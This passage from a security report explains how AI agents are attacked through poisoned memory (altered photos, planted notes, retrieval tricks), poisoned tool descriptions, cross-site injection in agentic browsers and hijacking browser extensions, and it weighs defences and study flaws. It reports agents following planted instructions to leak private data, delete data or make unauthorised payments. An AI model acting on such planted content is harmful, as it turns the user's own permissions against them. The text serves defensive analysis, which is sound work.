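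Closing the gap completely would require support from the browser or operating system. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent attach conditions to a click, such as the target's identity and position. The browser would then check the conditions and perform the click in a single step, or block the click and signal the agent to read the screen again. Current browsers have no general way to do this.

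## How does poisoned memory outlast the session that created it?

A fake button or a planted comment affects an agent only while it remains in the model's input. But if it leads the agent to save false content to memory, the agent's own software can put that content back into the input days later. The security analysis *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) warns that one successful write to memory can affect many later decisions, and that the cause is hard to find once the original input is gone.

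### How a saved item gets back to the model

Memory systems differ, but most handle a saved item in five steps, and an attacker can interfere with each of them.

| Step | What the software does | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Chooses what to save from a session | The page, email or picture that the item comes from |
| Summarising | Shortens the item, or describes a picture in words | What the summary claims, and whether it mentions the source |
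| Storage | Saves the item with its embedding | The entries themselves, if the attacker can reach the store or shares it with the victim |
| Retrieval | Finds the items most similar to the current request or screen | How similar a planted item is to future requests |
| Use | Copies those items into the model's input | How much weight the model gives them |

Many systems check very little before storing an item in memory. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) describes LUCID, an attack that planted misleading pictures in five memory systems. The four systems whose stored contents were inspected afterwards had all kept every planted item.

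Summarising can turn a misread picture into a stated fact. Mem0, a commercial system and one of the five, has a VLM describe each picture, extracts short factual sentences from the description and later searches only those sentences. If the VLM misdescribes the picture, Mem0 stores a confidently worded false sentence. Compressing the context can also remove an instruction that the agent should still follow, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) calls "instruction amnesia".

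To retrieve items, the software converts the current request into an embedding q and compares it with the stored embeddings e₁, e₂, and so on, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, eᵢ) = (q · eᵢ) / (|q| |eᵢ|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the two embeddings' lengths. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software retrieves the k items with the highest similarity. Bouzidi and colleagues used k = 3.

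Because k is small, an attacker can hide a true record without deleting it. Suppose Ana's agent, which saved a false note after comparing desk lamps, also saved the seller's lamp photo. Its memory already held a photo Ana had taken of her printer's ink cartridge. She now asks for more ink, and the software retrieves two items. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the ones in this example have two numbers each and length 1. The request's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

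| Stored item | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Page from the printer manual | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Ana's photo of her cartridge | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Seller's lamp photo, unaltered | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.00 |
| Seller's lamp photo, altered | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |

If the seller has not altered the lamp photo, the software retrieves the manual page and Ana's cartridge photo. The altered photo scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it ranks first, the manual page ranks second, and Ana's photo drops out. The model no longer receives the photo that shows which brand she uses. If the seller has also made the lamp photo resemble a picture of the seller's own cartridges, that brand now looks to the model like Ana's usual one, even though Ana still sees a lamp.

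Retrieving three items would return both Ana's photo and the altered one, and the model would have to guess which to use.

### Attacks that plant text

The first attacks on agents' memory used text. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made ChatGPT's Mac app leak its user's later conversations. OpenAI closed the route the data took out of the app, but untrusted content could still write to the memory.

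AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) targeted retrieval. The attacker put a few records directly into an agent's store and computed a short trigger phrase that gave any request containing it an embedding close to those records. The software then retrieved the planted records for requests with the phrase, but rarely for other requests. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. But the attacker needed write access to the store and a way to get the phrase into someone's request.

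MINJA (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need write access to an agent's memory to poison it. The attacker talked to the agent like any other user, and the agent saved misleading records of those conversations. The attack works only if users share a memory store, because the agent has to retrieve those records when it responds to other people.

A personal assistant usually has its own memory store, but it also reads email from strangers. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) presented MemGhost, an attack on personal agents that keep their memory in files. The main targets were OpenClaw and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code Agent SDK. The attacker prepares the malicious content on a stand-in agent and then needs only one attempt on the real one. The attacker wants the agent to save a false memory without telling its user, who could otherwise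 delete it.

Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reports that a single email can be enough to plant false information in an assistant's memory. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases. Pal (2026), in *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, describes a similar attack called GhostWriter, whose false memories influence an agent's actions as well as its answers.

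### Planting a picture for a later request

A planted picture can be harder to detect than a planted note, because a user or a filter can read the note but the picture may look entirely ordinary. In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) attacked a simulated shopping assistant that saves users' photos to learn their tastes. In one example, the assistant's memory contains a photo of the user's living room that an attacker has slightly altered. The photo has no effect until the user asks for a home office desk. The assistant then retrieves it and recommends furniture from the attacker's brand.

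The attacker has to alter the photo before knowing what the user will ask. Qian's method collects 100 likely requests, such as product descriptions and paraphrases of them. It then changes the photo's colour values by at most 8 out of 255, to move its embedding towards those requests and towards the attacker's product. For each request, it tries to increase this share:

exp(s / 0.07) / Σₘ exp(sₘ / 0.07)

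Here s is the similarity between the request and the altered photo, and the sum runs over the items in memory. The small divisor exaggerates differences, so a lead of 0.1 in similarity gives an item about four times the weight. Because the sum includes the other items, the attacker needs some idea of what else is in the victim's memory to predict whether the photo will be retrieved.

Qian ran 1,000 simulated sessions covering shopping, interior design and travel. The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. Some would have matched without the attack because the attacker's product suited the request. After checks that included removing the planted photo and rerunning the agent, Qian attributed 82.3% to the attack.

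That figure applies when the attacker prepared the photo on the same image encoder that the assistant uses for retrieval. With a different encoder, success averaged 68.8%. It fell to 61.2% when only 30% of the real requests overlapped with those the attacker had prepared for. Qian also reports that larger memories weaken the attack but gives no figures, and real accounts may hold far more items than the simulated ones.

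The attacker must also get the picture into the memory of someone else's assistant, because uploading it to their own account only distorts their own recommendations. They could post it on a platform and hope that other users' assistants save it. Qian describes this route but does not measure how often it would work.

*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose when poisoned memories are retrieved, without having to predict requests. The target is a web agent that searches its memory using each new screenshot as the query. The attacker must place several linked entries in the agent's memory before it starts work, and later get a small visual mark onto a page it visits. The mark gives different pages similar embeddings, close to that of one planted entry and far from those of unmarked pages. The agent rarely retrieves the entries until it reaches a marked page.

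One planted entry is a screenshot containing the mark, which makes retrieval work. Another states the attacker's goal. A third is a picture with faint text and small pixel changes designed to make the model put its memory ahead of the user's request. The attacker can change the goal without recomputing the pictures.

The researchers tested this with four models and three agent frameworks: SeeAct, LiteWebAgent and an agent in the style of ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions. Each combination faced four kinds of attacker goal, for 48 tests in total. In all but one test, the agents retrieved the planted entries on more than 90% of marked pages, but what they did next varied widely. The table gives GPT-5.4's end-to-end success rate, meaning how often it both retrieved the entries and took the attacker's action.

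| Attacker's goal | SeeAct | LiteWebAgent | ReAct-style agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting the user to a fraudulent page | 80.0% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Unauthorised financial operation | 28.6% | 75.2% | 34.8% |
| Leaking private data | 92.7% | 94.4% | 22.5% |
| Deleting data | 87.8% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The experiment's highest and lowest figures both come from GPT-5.4 in the same framework, so no single number describes how vulnerable the model is.

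Zhang, Sun and colleagues seem to have calculated these rates by multiplying two others:

end-to-end rate = retrieval rate × action rate after retrieval

For the private data test on the ReAct-style agent, multiplying 53.57% by 42.05% gives the 22.5% in the table. Nearly all the other results match in the same way. In one variant, the agent never retrieved the entries but had an action rate of 94%, so the researchers must have shown it the entries directly. The product is a reasonable estimate but may not be a count of complete attacks.

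The action rates may also count actions that the agent started but did not finish. Without an attack, SeeAct completed only 12% to 18% of its ordinary tasks, so it is unlikely to have completed long tasks for the attacker 90% of the time.

Once the agent had retrieved the poisoned entries, pictures added less to the attack than its design suggests. In a test on SeeAct with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time when the planted goal and the urging to follow it were only in text. Faint text inside a picture raised this to 84.9%, and pixel changes raised it to 94.0%. The attack never succeeded without the picture used for retrieval. But most of its success came from ordinary text, which a filter could have read.

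### Changing which tool the agent picks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe an agent's choice at step t as:

aₜ = π(g, oₜ, rₜ)

The model and the software around it, together written as π, determine the action aₜ from the user's goal g, the current page oₜ and the retrieved memory rₜ. An attacker who controls only rₜ can therefore change the action, including which tool the agent chooses, even if the goal and the page are genuine.

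Suppose an agent can send invoices through an accountant's secure portal or by email. It retrieves a saved "lesson" that the portal loses files and email is more reliable. The agent may then choose email every time, although the user never asked for email. A list of approved tools would not prevent this, because the user has approved both.

*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "memory control flow attacks"; "control flow" is the programming term for the order in which a program carries out its operations. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) targets the records of past tasks that agents retrieve as experience. *Taming OpenClaw* demonstrates a simpler version, in which an attacker gets OpenClaw to add an invented rule to its memory that then governs later sessions.

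Poisoned memory can be harder to notice when it changes which tool an agent chooses than when it changes what the agent says in conversation. A false answer about a preference may surprise the user, but few people know which of several tools their agent normally uses.

### Could an attacker alter a photo that the user took?

LUCID assumes a stronger attacker than the other image attacks do. This attacker can alter the user's own photos before the agent saves them, again through small changes to the pixels.

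Bouzidi and colleagues call one version poisoning, which targets a photo that the user and agent have already discussed. In their example, a user shares a photo of a dog called Milo, and the agent says that he looks like a Cocker Spaniel. Weeks later, the user asks what breed the dog in the photo was, and the agent answers Brittany Spaniel. The other version, injection, uses a new photo on a topic that the memory doesn't cover. For example, someone with a dairy allergy might photograph pasta with Parmesan. The attacker alters the photo so that a model mistakes it for a bowl of fruit, and the agent later says that the meal was safe.

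With GPT-4o as the model, poisoning succeeded 61.6% of the time on average across the five memory systems, and injection 58.4%.

| Memory system | How it finds saved items | Poisoning | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | Takes the most similar items from a list | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| NGMemory | Links similar items and follows the links | 37.2% | 81.3% |
| AUGUSTUS | Also looks for shared keywords | 48.3% | 43.8% |
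| UniversalRAG | First decides whether to search text or pictures | 79.3% | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | Searches sentences that describe the pictures | 61.8% | 37.5% |

The poisoning figures overstate how often the agent gave a wrong answer. An attack counted as a success if the response resembled the attacker's chosen picture. When the researchers stored that picture instead of an altered photo, the success rate equalled the retrieval rate on every system. The measure therefore mostly shows whether the software retrieved the attacker's picture. Correct answers fell by only about 17%, partly because the agent could often work out the answer from the text of the old conversation.

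The injection test is more direct because it measured false claims in the agent's answers, but it was small. The GPT-4o results are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 questions per memory system, so one answer changes a rate by about six percentage points. Bouzidi and colleagues also don't report how often the agent made the same false claims about unaltered photos. In two of the four categories the false answer was "yes", so some of the attack's recorded successes may be ordinary mistakes.

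The same poisoned memories affected models very differently. On UniversalRAG, poisoning succeeded only 6.0% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 75.7% to 89.2% with the four other models. The software retrieved the altered photos about as often for Claude as for the others, so the difference arose when the model read them. Claude's answers still got worse, and their score from an AI judge fell from 0.552 to 0.475. Injection worked on Claude 56.3% of the time, the same as on GPT-4o.

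Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with an agent's images by taking over a service that delivers them, planting a software component between the camera and the agent, or altering a web page picture that the agent later saves. The first two would give an attacker much more power than LUCID requires. Someone who controls the software between a camera and an agent can read every photo and could replace one, so changing pixels would mainly help them avoid being noticed. Any seller could alter a picture on a web page, but that would affect only pictures the agent collects online, so Milo's photo would be safe.

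Changing a photo on its way from the camera would also cause a delay that most users would notice, because each image needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing on one consumer graphics card. An attacker with better hardware could shorten the delay.

The poisoning attack also uses information an outsider would rarely have. Bouzidi and colleagues say that their attacker knows nothing about the contents of the memory, but their method uses the question the user will ask later, the correct answer and the text of the earlier conversation to decide what the altered photo should resemble. A real attacker would have to guess all of these.

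The paper's appendix says that the researchers replaced the stored caption as well as the image, which conflicts with the claim that LUCID changes only images. In Milo's case, the new caption names the wrong breed twice. But elsewhere the paper says that a VLM wrote the caption from the altered photo. If the tests used replacement captions, some of the success came from ordinary false text. A test with a false caption and an unaltered photo would show how much. The appendix mentions a text-only version of the conversations, but the published results omit it.

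LUCID is therefore good evidence that memory systems accept misleading pictures and return them later, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could corrupt photos taken by the user.

### One picture in many agents' memories

Agents that exchange pictures can pass a poisoned memory to each other. Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated this in *Agent Smith* (2024) with up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. The simulation paired agents at random in each round. One agent in each pair retrieved a picture from its memory and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the picture in its own memory.

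Researchers altered one picture so that agents would tend to retrieve it and would produce harmful text when they did. They put it in the memory of one agent among a million and did not intervene again. The infection reached almost all of the agents in 27 to 31 rounds.

The spread follows the same kind of equation as an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that are infected, β the chance that an infected agent passes the picture on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A clean agent can catch the infection only when it is the one answering, which happens half the time, and when its partner is infected. The change in c per round is therefore roughly:

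βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

If the chance of transmission, β, is 0.8 and the chance of recovery, γ, is 0.1, the infection settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75% of the agents. If γ rises to 0.4, the infection dies out. A defence can therefore let some transfers through and still end the infection, as long as the chance of recovery is at least half the chance of transmission.

Real agents would probably be harder to infect than the simulated ones, which all ran the same open model that the attacker had full access to. Pixel changes made for one model seldom control the actions of an unrelated one, so a mixture of models should slow the spread. An attacker could still target many copies of one popular agent.

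### Checking what goes into memory

Bouzidi and colleagues tested several filters against injection on four memory systems, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 35.9% of the time on average. Asking a language model to judge each caption before saving it made no difference, because the false captions were fluent and plausible and the judge could not see what the photo showed. A filter based on the captions' wording blocked 17 of 20 false ones. It cut the attack's success rate on UniversalRAG from 43.8% to 18.8% but did not help on the other three systems, where the rest of the saved conversation was enough for retrieval.

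Blurring each photo and then writing a new caption lowered the average to 15.6%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 18.8%. Neither noticeably reduced the quality of ordinary answers. But the new caption would also have replaced any false one, so the test does not show how much the blurring contributed. Blurring did far less against WebMirage, the attack on product photos.

Filters that look for harmful content also do poorly, because a planted memory can resemble an ordinary record. Against MemVenom on SeeAct, fixed safety rules reduced the attack success rate from 94.0% to 77.7%, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, reduced it to 75.9%. Llama Guard did better on the ReAct-style agent, where it reduced the rate from 80.2% to 50.7%.

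### Labelling, separating and deleting memories

Provenance labels record where a memory came from. Qian tested labels that stored the upload time, a coded form of the sender's network address and a fingerprint of the file, so the software could detect tampering and flag suspicious sources. The labels reduced the success rate of Visual Inception only from 82.3% to 79.8%, because the attacker's misleading photo had arrived through a normal upload and nobody had changed it since, so its label was accurate.

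Software could instead use labels to limit what a memory can influence. For example, a memory that came from a web page might affect which products the agent shows but never where it sends money. None of the three image studies tested this separation. It could have stopped Ana's agent from buying ink at the seller's shop, provided the agent kept the label when it summarised the page. However, the agent would have to ask the user more often, even when what it learned online is true. Separation would also fail against LUCID, because the altered photo comes from the user's own camera and would carry the user's label.

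Giving each user a separate memory store blocks MINJA's route. But developers often share a store so that the agent can use what it learns from one user when helping another, and separate stores prevent this.

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. If a false note is relevant to one daily session in ten, a 90-day limit allows about nine affected sessions and a 30-day limit about three. But expiry also removes facts that users rarely repeat, such as an allergy. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot rely on memories losing their influence with age. However, they tested only questions asked immediately, or after three or six further turns of conversation. On UniversalRAG, attacks using a planted picture succeeded 65% of the time immediately, 45% after three turns and 75% after six. The test did not cover months of use or actual deletion.

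Deleting the original poisoned item may not undo the attack. Qian points out that an agent's hijacked recommendations can reinforce the attacker's influence later. If the agent has already saved a preference for the attacker's brand, removing the altered photo leaves that preference in place. *Taming OpenClaw* recommends restoring the memory from an earlier checkpoint, which would remove both the photo and the preference. It would also erase everything true that the agent had learned since the checkpoint, and someone must first notice the attack and work out roughly when it began.

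### Testing what each memory does to the plan

The largest reduction in these experiments came from Qian's own defence, CognitiveGuard, which works in two stages. When a user uploads a photo, an image generator adds a little noise and then reconstructs the picture, which tends to erase small pixel changes. Later, when the agent retrieves memories to answer a request, the software repeats the planning without each memory in turn and measures the difference:

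divergence = 1 − cos(p, p₋)

Here p is the embedding of the original plan and p₋ is the embedding of the plan made without that memory. CognitiveGuard flags a memory if the divergence is above 0.7. It also uses a language model to score each memory's relevance to the request, and flags those with low scores.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Delay per uploaded photo | Delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|
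| None | 82.3% | None | None |
| Provenance labels | 79.8% | None | 0.08 s |
| Photo reconstruction only | 45.2% | 0.3 s | None |
| CognitiveGuard with a smaller model | 12.1% | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| CognitiveGuard, plans repeated in parallel | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |
| CognitiveGuard, plans repeated one by one | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s |

The delay matters more for some agents than for others. A person asking for furniture advice may not mind waiting six seconds, but when an agent works on a live screen, the software should finish the check before taking the screenshot.

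CognitiveGuard had a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Lowering the divergence threshold to 0.5 cut the attack success rate to 5.1% but raised the false alarm rate to 12.4%. The defence also needs retuning for each subject. Qian had tuned it for shopping, and the attack succeeded on 18.5% of healthcare requests, with 8.2% false alarms. Retuning lowered these rates to 9.7% and 3.5%. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked succeeded 24.7% of the time.

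A deeper problem with the divergence test is that useful memories also change plans. If someone with a nut allergy asks for dinner ideas, removing the allergy from memory ought to change the suggestions a great deal. The test can show that a memory made a difference, but not whether the memory is true.

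## How do tools turn a wrong instruction into harm?

The model can turn a planted comment, an altered photo or a false note in the agent's memory into a tool request, such as a request to send an email. The harm comes when the software carries out that request with the user's permissions.

The standard example of a confused deputy is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler ran on a shared machine and could write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A customer with no access to the folder told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, not whether the customer could, so the compiler overwrote the records.

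An agent that holds Ana's logins is in the same position. When Ana signs in to her email, the mail site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her on later requests. The browser sends this cookie with every request to the mail site, including requests her agent makes because of an instruction in a stranger's product review. The site carries out those requests because the cookie is valid.

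The compiler's developers could have checked the customer's own rights before writing to the file, but an agent's developers often cannot tell whose text led to a request.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

An agent can leak its user's secrets if it can access private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attack needs all three because the attacker puts instructions in the content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it to the attacker.

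Each tool may look harmless on its own, but the number of possible leaks grows quickly as users connect more tools. If an agent reads four kinds of content from strangers, has access to five private accounts and can send information out in three ways, then 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations could produce a leak. One more way of sending information out adds 20.

An agent that can only open web pages can still leak private data. The web address it opens can contain a password or a line from an email, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs.

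Brave demonstrated a complete leak on Comet. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes how Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. The user only asked Comet to summarise the page.

| What the agent did | An ordinary reason to do it | What it added to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Read the Reddit page, including the covered comment | Summarising the page | The attacker's instructions |
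| Opened the user's email | Looking for a message | The user's login |
| Read the messages | Summarising the inbox | Private data |
| Sent their text to an outside server | Submitting a form | A way out |

A user might reasonably ask for any of these actions, so a check that considers one action at a time would have little reason to block them. To detect the harm, it would need a record that the text sent in the last step came from the user's email and that the instruction to send it came from Reddit.

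Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a browser with a built-in agent into trust zones that can be used to describe such leaks: the agent's conversation and local state, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. In the Comet leak, messages moved from the mail site's zone into the conversation, and from there to the internet. Even without an attack, anything the agent sends to a model on another company's servers leaves the user's control.

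Only data theft requires all three ingredients. A planted instruction that makes an agent delete a folder or order the wrong ink harms the user even though no data reaches the attacker.

Brave's leak and the attacks that the security company Zenity Labs presented at the Black Hat conference in 2026 were demonstrations. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity turned five browser agents against their users with an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, without the victims clicking anything. Outside demonstrations, Google found data-stealing instructions on public web pages, but this does not show that any agent obeyed them.

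### Results, descriptions and the tool itself

An attacker can reach an agent through the content a tool returns, through the tool's description or through the tool's own code.

| Route | Who can use it | What the model receives | Would a model that ignored planted instructions be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content a tool returns | Anyone who can write a page, email or file that the tool reads | Hostile content inside a genuine result | Yes |
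| A tool's description | Whoever writes the description or can edit it | Hostile text among the directions for using tools | Only if it also distrusted descriptions |
| A tool's code | Whoever runs the tool or has broken into it | Possibly nothing unusual | No |

Most of the attacks in earlier sections used tool results, since a screenshot or a web page is the result of a tool call. Tool descriptions matter more now that agents can connect to tools run by other people, as many do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server sends the agent's software a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The software copies this list into the model's input so the model can choose a tool, and the user may never read the list.

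Suppose the description of a weather tool contains an instruction to read a private file before doing anything else. The model receives this text even if the user never asks about the weather. A poisoned description can therefore change how an agent uses other tools without the poisoned tool ever running.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work with establishing this route. ToolHijacker and ToolCommander altered tool descriptions to influence which tool a model picks. Poisoned memory can also influence that choice. MCPTox tested poisoned descriptions on real MCP servers, and Full-Schema Poisoning spread the hostile text through the rest of a tool's specification.

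A malicious tool can cause harm without fooling the model. If Ana's agent correctly asks an invoicing tool to email her accountant, the tool's code can also send a copy of the email to someone else. The model's reasoning and request would look normal in a log. The tool can misuse only the data it receives and the permissions it runs with, but its description or results can persuade the agent to hand over more.

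An adversarial perturbation can also trigger a tool call. Fu, Wang and colleagues gave one of the first demonstrations in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (2023). Their white-box attack altered pictures so that the model wrote requests to delete calendar events, book a hotel or leak a private conversation. The model wrote a correctly formatted request about 98% of the time. Such a request may still not cause harm, as the AgentHijack experiment showed.

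### Identical text in a result and in a description

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a model that resists hostile text in one place also resists it in another. They gave agents an extra tool that the attacker controlled and put the same text either in the tool's results or in its description. According to the text, the tool would return corrupted output unless the agent first completed an extra step, which was the attacker's goal.

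The experiment tested 13 language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. It used no images. A program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives the average success rate over the four kinds of task for five of the models.

| Model | Text in the tool's results | Text in its description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
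| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the second most resistant of the 13 models when the text was in a tool's result, but the least resistant when it was in a tool's description. A developer who relied on the first test would have picked the wrong model for an agent that connects to strangers' tools.

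Among the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two tests. Two completely unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, or 39. A common measure of agreement subtracts the pairs that changed order from those that did not and divides by the total:

(43 − 35) / 78 ≈ 0.10

Identical rankings would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0, so a model's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on the other. Some of the swaps involved models with similar scores and could be due to chance. The paper gives two confidence intervals for the share of swapped pairs, 39.7% to 52.6% in the main text and 33.3% to 57.7% in the appendix, but even at the lowest of these figures, a third of the pairs changed order.

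Descriptions were slightly less dangerous on average, so the evidence supports the change in ranking better than any claim that descriptions are more dangerous. Testing only results understated the worse of a model's two scores by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4 points, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the gap.

Several features of the design could have affected the rankings. A warning about how to use a tool is more natural in a description than in a result, so different wording might have changed the order. A model reads every description before it chooses a tool but reads a result only if it calls that tool, so some models may have scored well on results partly because they called the attacker's tool less often. The number of cases also varied, with eight models facing 175 in each position and five facing 403.

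In a follow-up outside AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Flash was again much more vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions, and GPT-4.1 to attacks through tool results. Llama 3.3 had been more vulnerable through results, but this time the attack succeeded 75% of the time through descriptions and 25% through results. Which route works better against a model may therefore depend on the task and the surrounding software, although the follow-up had only four scenarios.

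Defences also worked unevenly. On banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request to the model cut the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tool specifications from the model stopped both kinds of attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

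### How an agent crosses the boundaries between websites

The same-origin policy lets people safely keep their bank open in one browser tab and an untrustworthy site in another. It stops code from one origin (roughly, a website's address) from reading or changing pages from another. It also separates a page from advertisements and other content that load from elsewhere into an iframe, a frame within the page.

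The policy restricts code on web pages but not users, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in another. An agent that acts for the user can do the same. If it reads one site's content and follows another site's instructions, it carries data between the sites, which neither site's code could do.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They built test pages on two domains and asked each agent to summarise pages, answer questions about them and type into them. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

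| Agent | Read iframes from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
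| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A page can use an agent to steal data this way only if the agent can both read across sites and act. Copilot could read every open tab but could not type into a page, so a page could not use it to send data out this way. Four agents had both abilities: Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet.

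Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude was the only agent that ran its own JavaScript, and it could do so even inside iframes from other sites because it is a browser extension with permission to access every site.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains an iframe from another site, and asks for a summary. The agent reads the page and the iframe, along with an instruction to put the summary into a form. It fills in the form, which submits itself, and the attacker receives the iframe's contents.

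This version has limited reach today, because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them, and browsers often withhold the cookies an embedded site needs to show the user's private information. The researchers also made an iframe steal data from the page around it, which is more worrying because a malicious advertisement on a trustworthy site could do the same.

The researchers did not find a working injection for Gemini, Claude or Comet. These three agents refused even in the test shown in the table's last column, where the user made the attacker's job easier by telling the agent to do what the page said. But the boundary between websites holds in these agents only as long as the model resists injections. The researchers were not trying to write sophisticated ones, and others have since succeeded against all three agents.

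Chat history can carry information between sites without any injection. Each test page named animals that a fictional Alice liked. When the researchers asked Comet for all of them, it listed seven kinds from earlier pages and conversations. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site, Comet might later have given the site's phone number as the real bank's.

Among the vendors, Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not include a full end-to-end injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not answered when the paper came out. A later news release from the University of Washington, the researchers' university, says that Perplexity also declined the report. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research.

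The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Some of the table is probably out of date, at least for Edge. Its agent could act on pages by the time of a demonstration published in September.

### When another program gives the orders

A browser extension can sometimes command an agent directly, without planting instructions for the model to read. In that case, the confused deputy is the software around the model, which accepts a command from an unauthorized program.

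LayerX found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome in April 2026 and called it ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any message from the claude.ai website without checking which script had sent it, so another extension could send it messages by running a script there. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could get around Anthropic's first fix by switching Claude's extension to a privileged mode without the user's knowledge. Anthropic also limited outside programs to giving Claude nine fixed tasks instead of arbitrary instructions.

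In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start those tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar, according to The Hacker News (2026). Claude's extension started a task when a certain button on claude.ai was clicked, without checking whether a person had clicked it. Browsers label clicks generated by scripts, so the extension could check the label with one line of code.

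The attack works only if the victim has installed a malicious or compromised extension that can run scripts on claude.ai and Claude's browser control is on, as it is by default after setup. In the default mode, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

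Only an extension with access to claude.ai could do this, so Constantin (2026) overstates the danger in *AI agent security* by writing that any extension could. An extension with access to every site could already read Gmail in an open tab, so an attacker gains most from Claude when the malicious extension can reach claude.ai but not the user's email. Manifold demonstrated that the forged click started a task, but The Hacker News does not describe a step that sends the user's mail to an attacker, who would still need a way to get the mail out.

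Manifold reported the flaw in May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News inspected version 1.0.80 of the extension, released on 7 July, and found the flaw was still there. As of 14 July there was no patch. Switching Claude models made no difference because the fault was in the extension's code.

In September, Forever Security demonstrated a broader attack, BragJack, which used one browser extension to reach the AI assistants in five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026). Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can perform actions and a part on the company's servers that selects them. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com. BragJack's extension inserted its own code into that page and sent commands that appeared to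 come from the vendor.

The attacker's extension must already be running in the victim's browser. It needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change the browser's network traffic. What it gained depended on the product:

- In Chrome it could read files on the computer, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone, but it could not control the agent.
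- In Comet it could control the agent, read files, take screenshots and see the browsing history.
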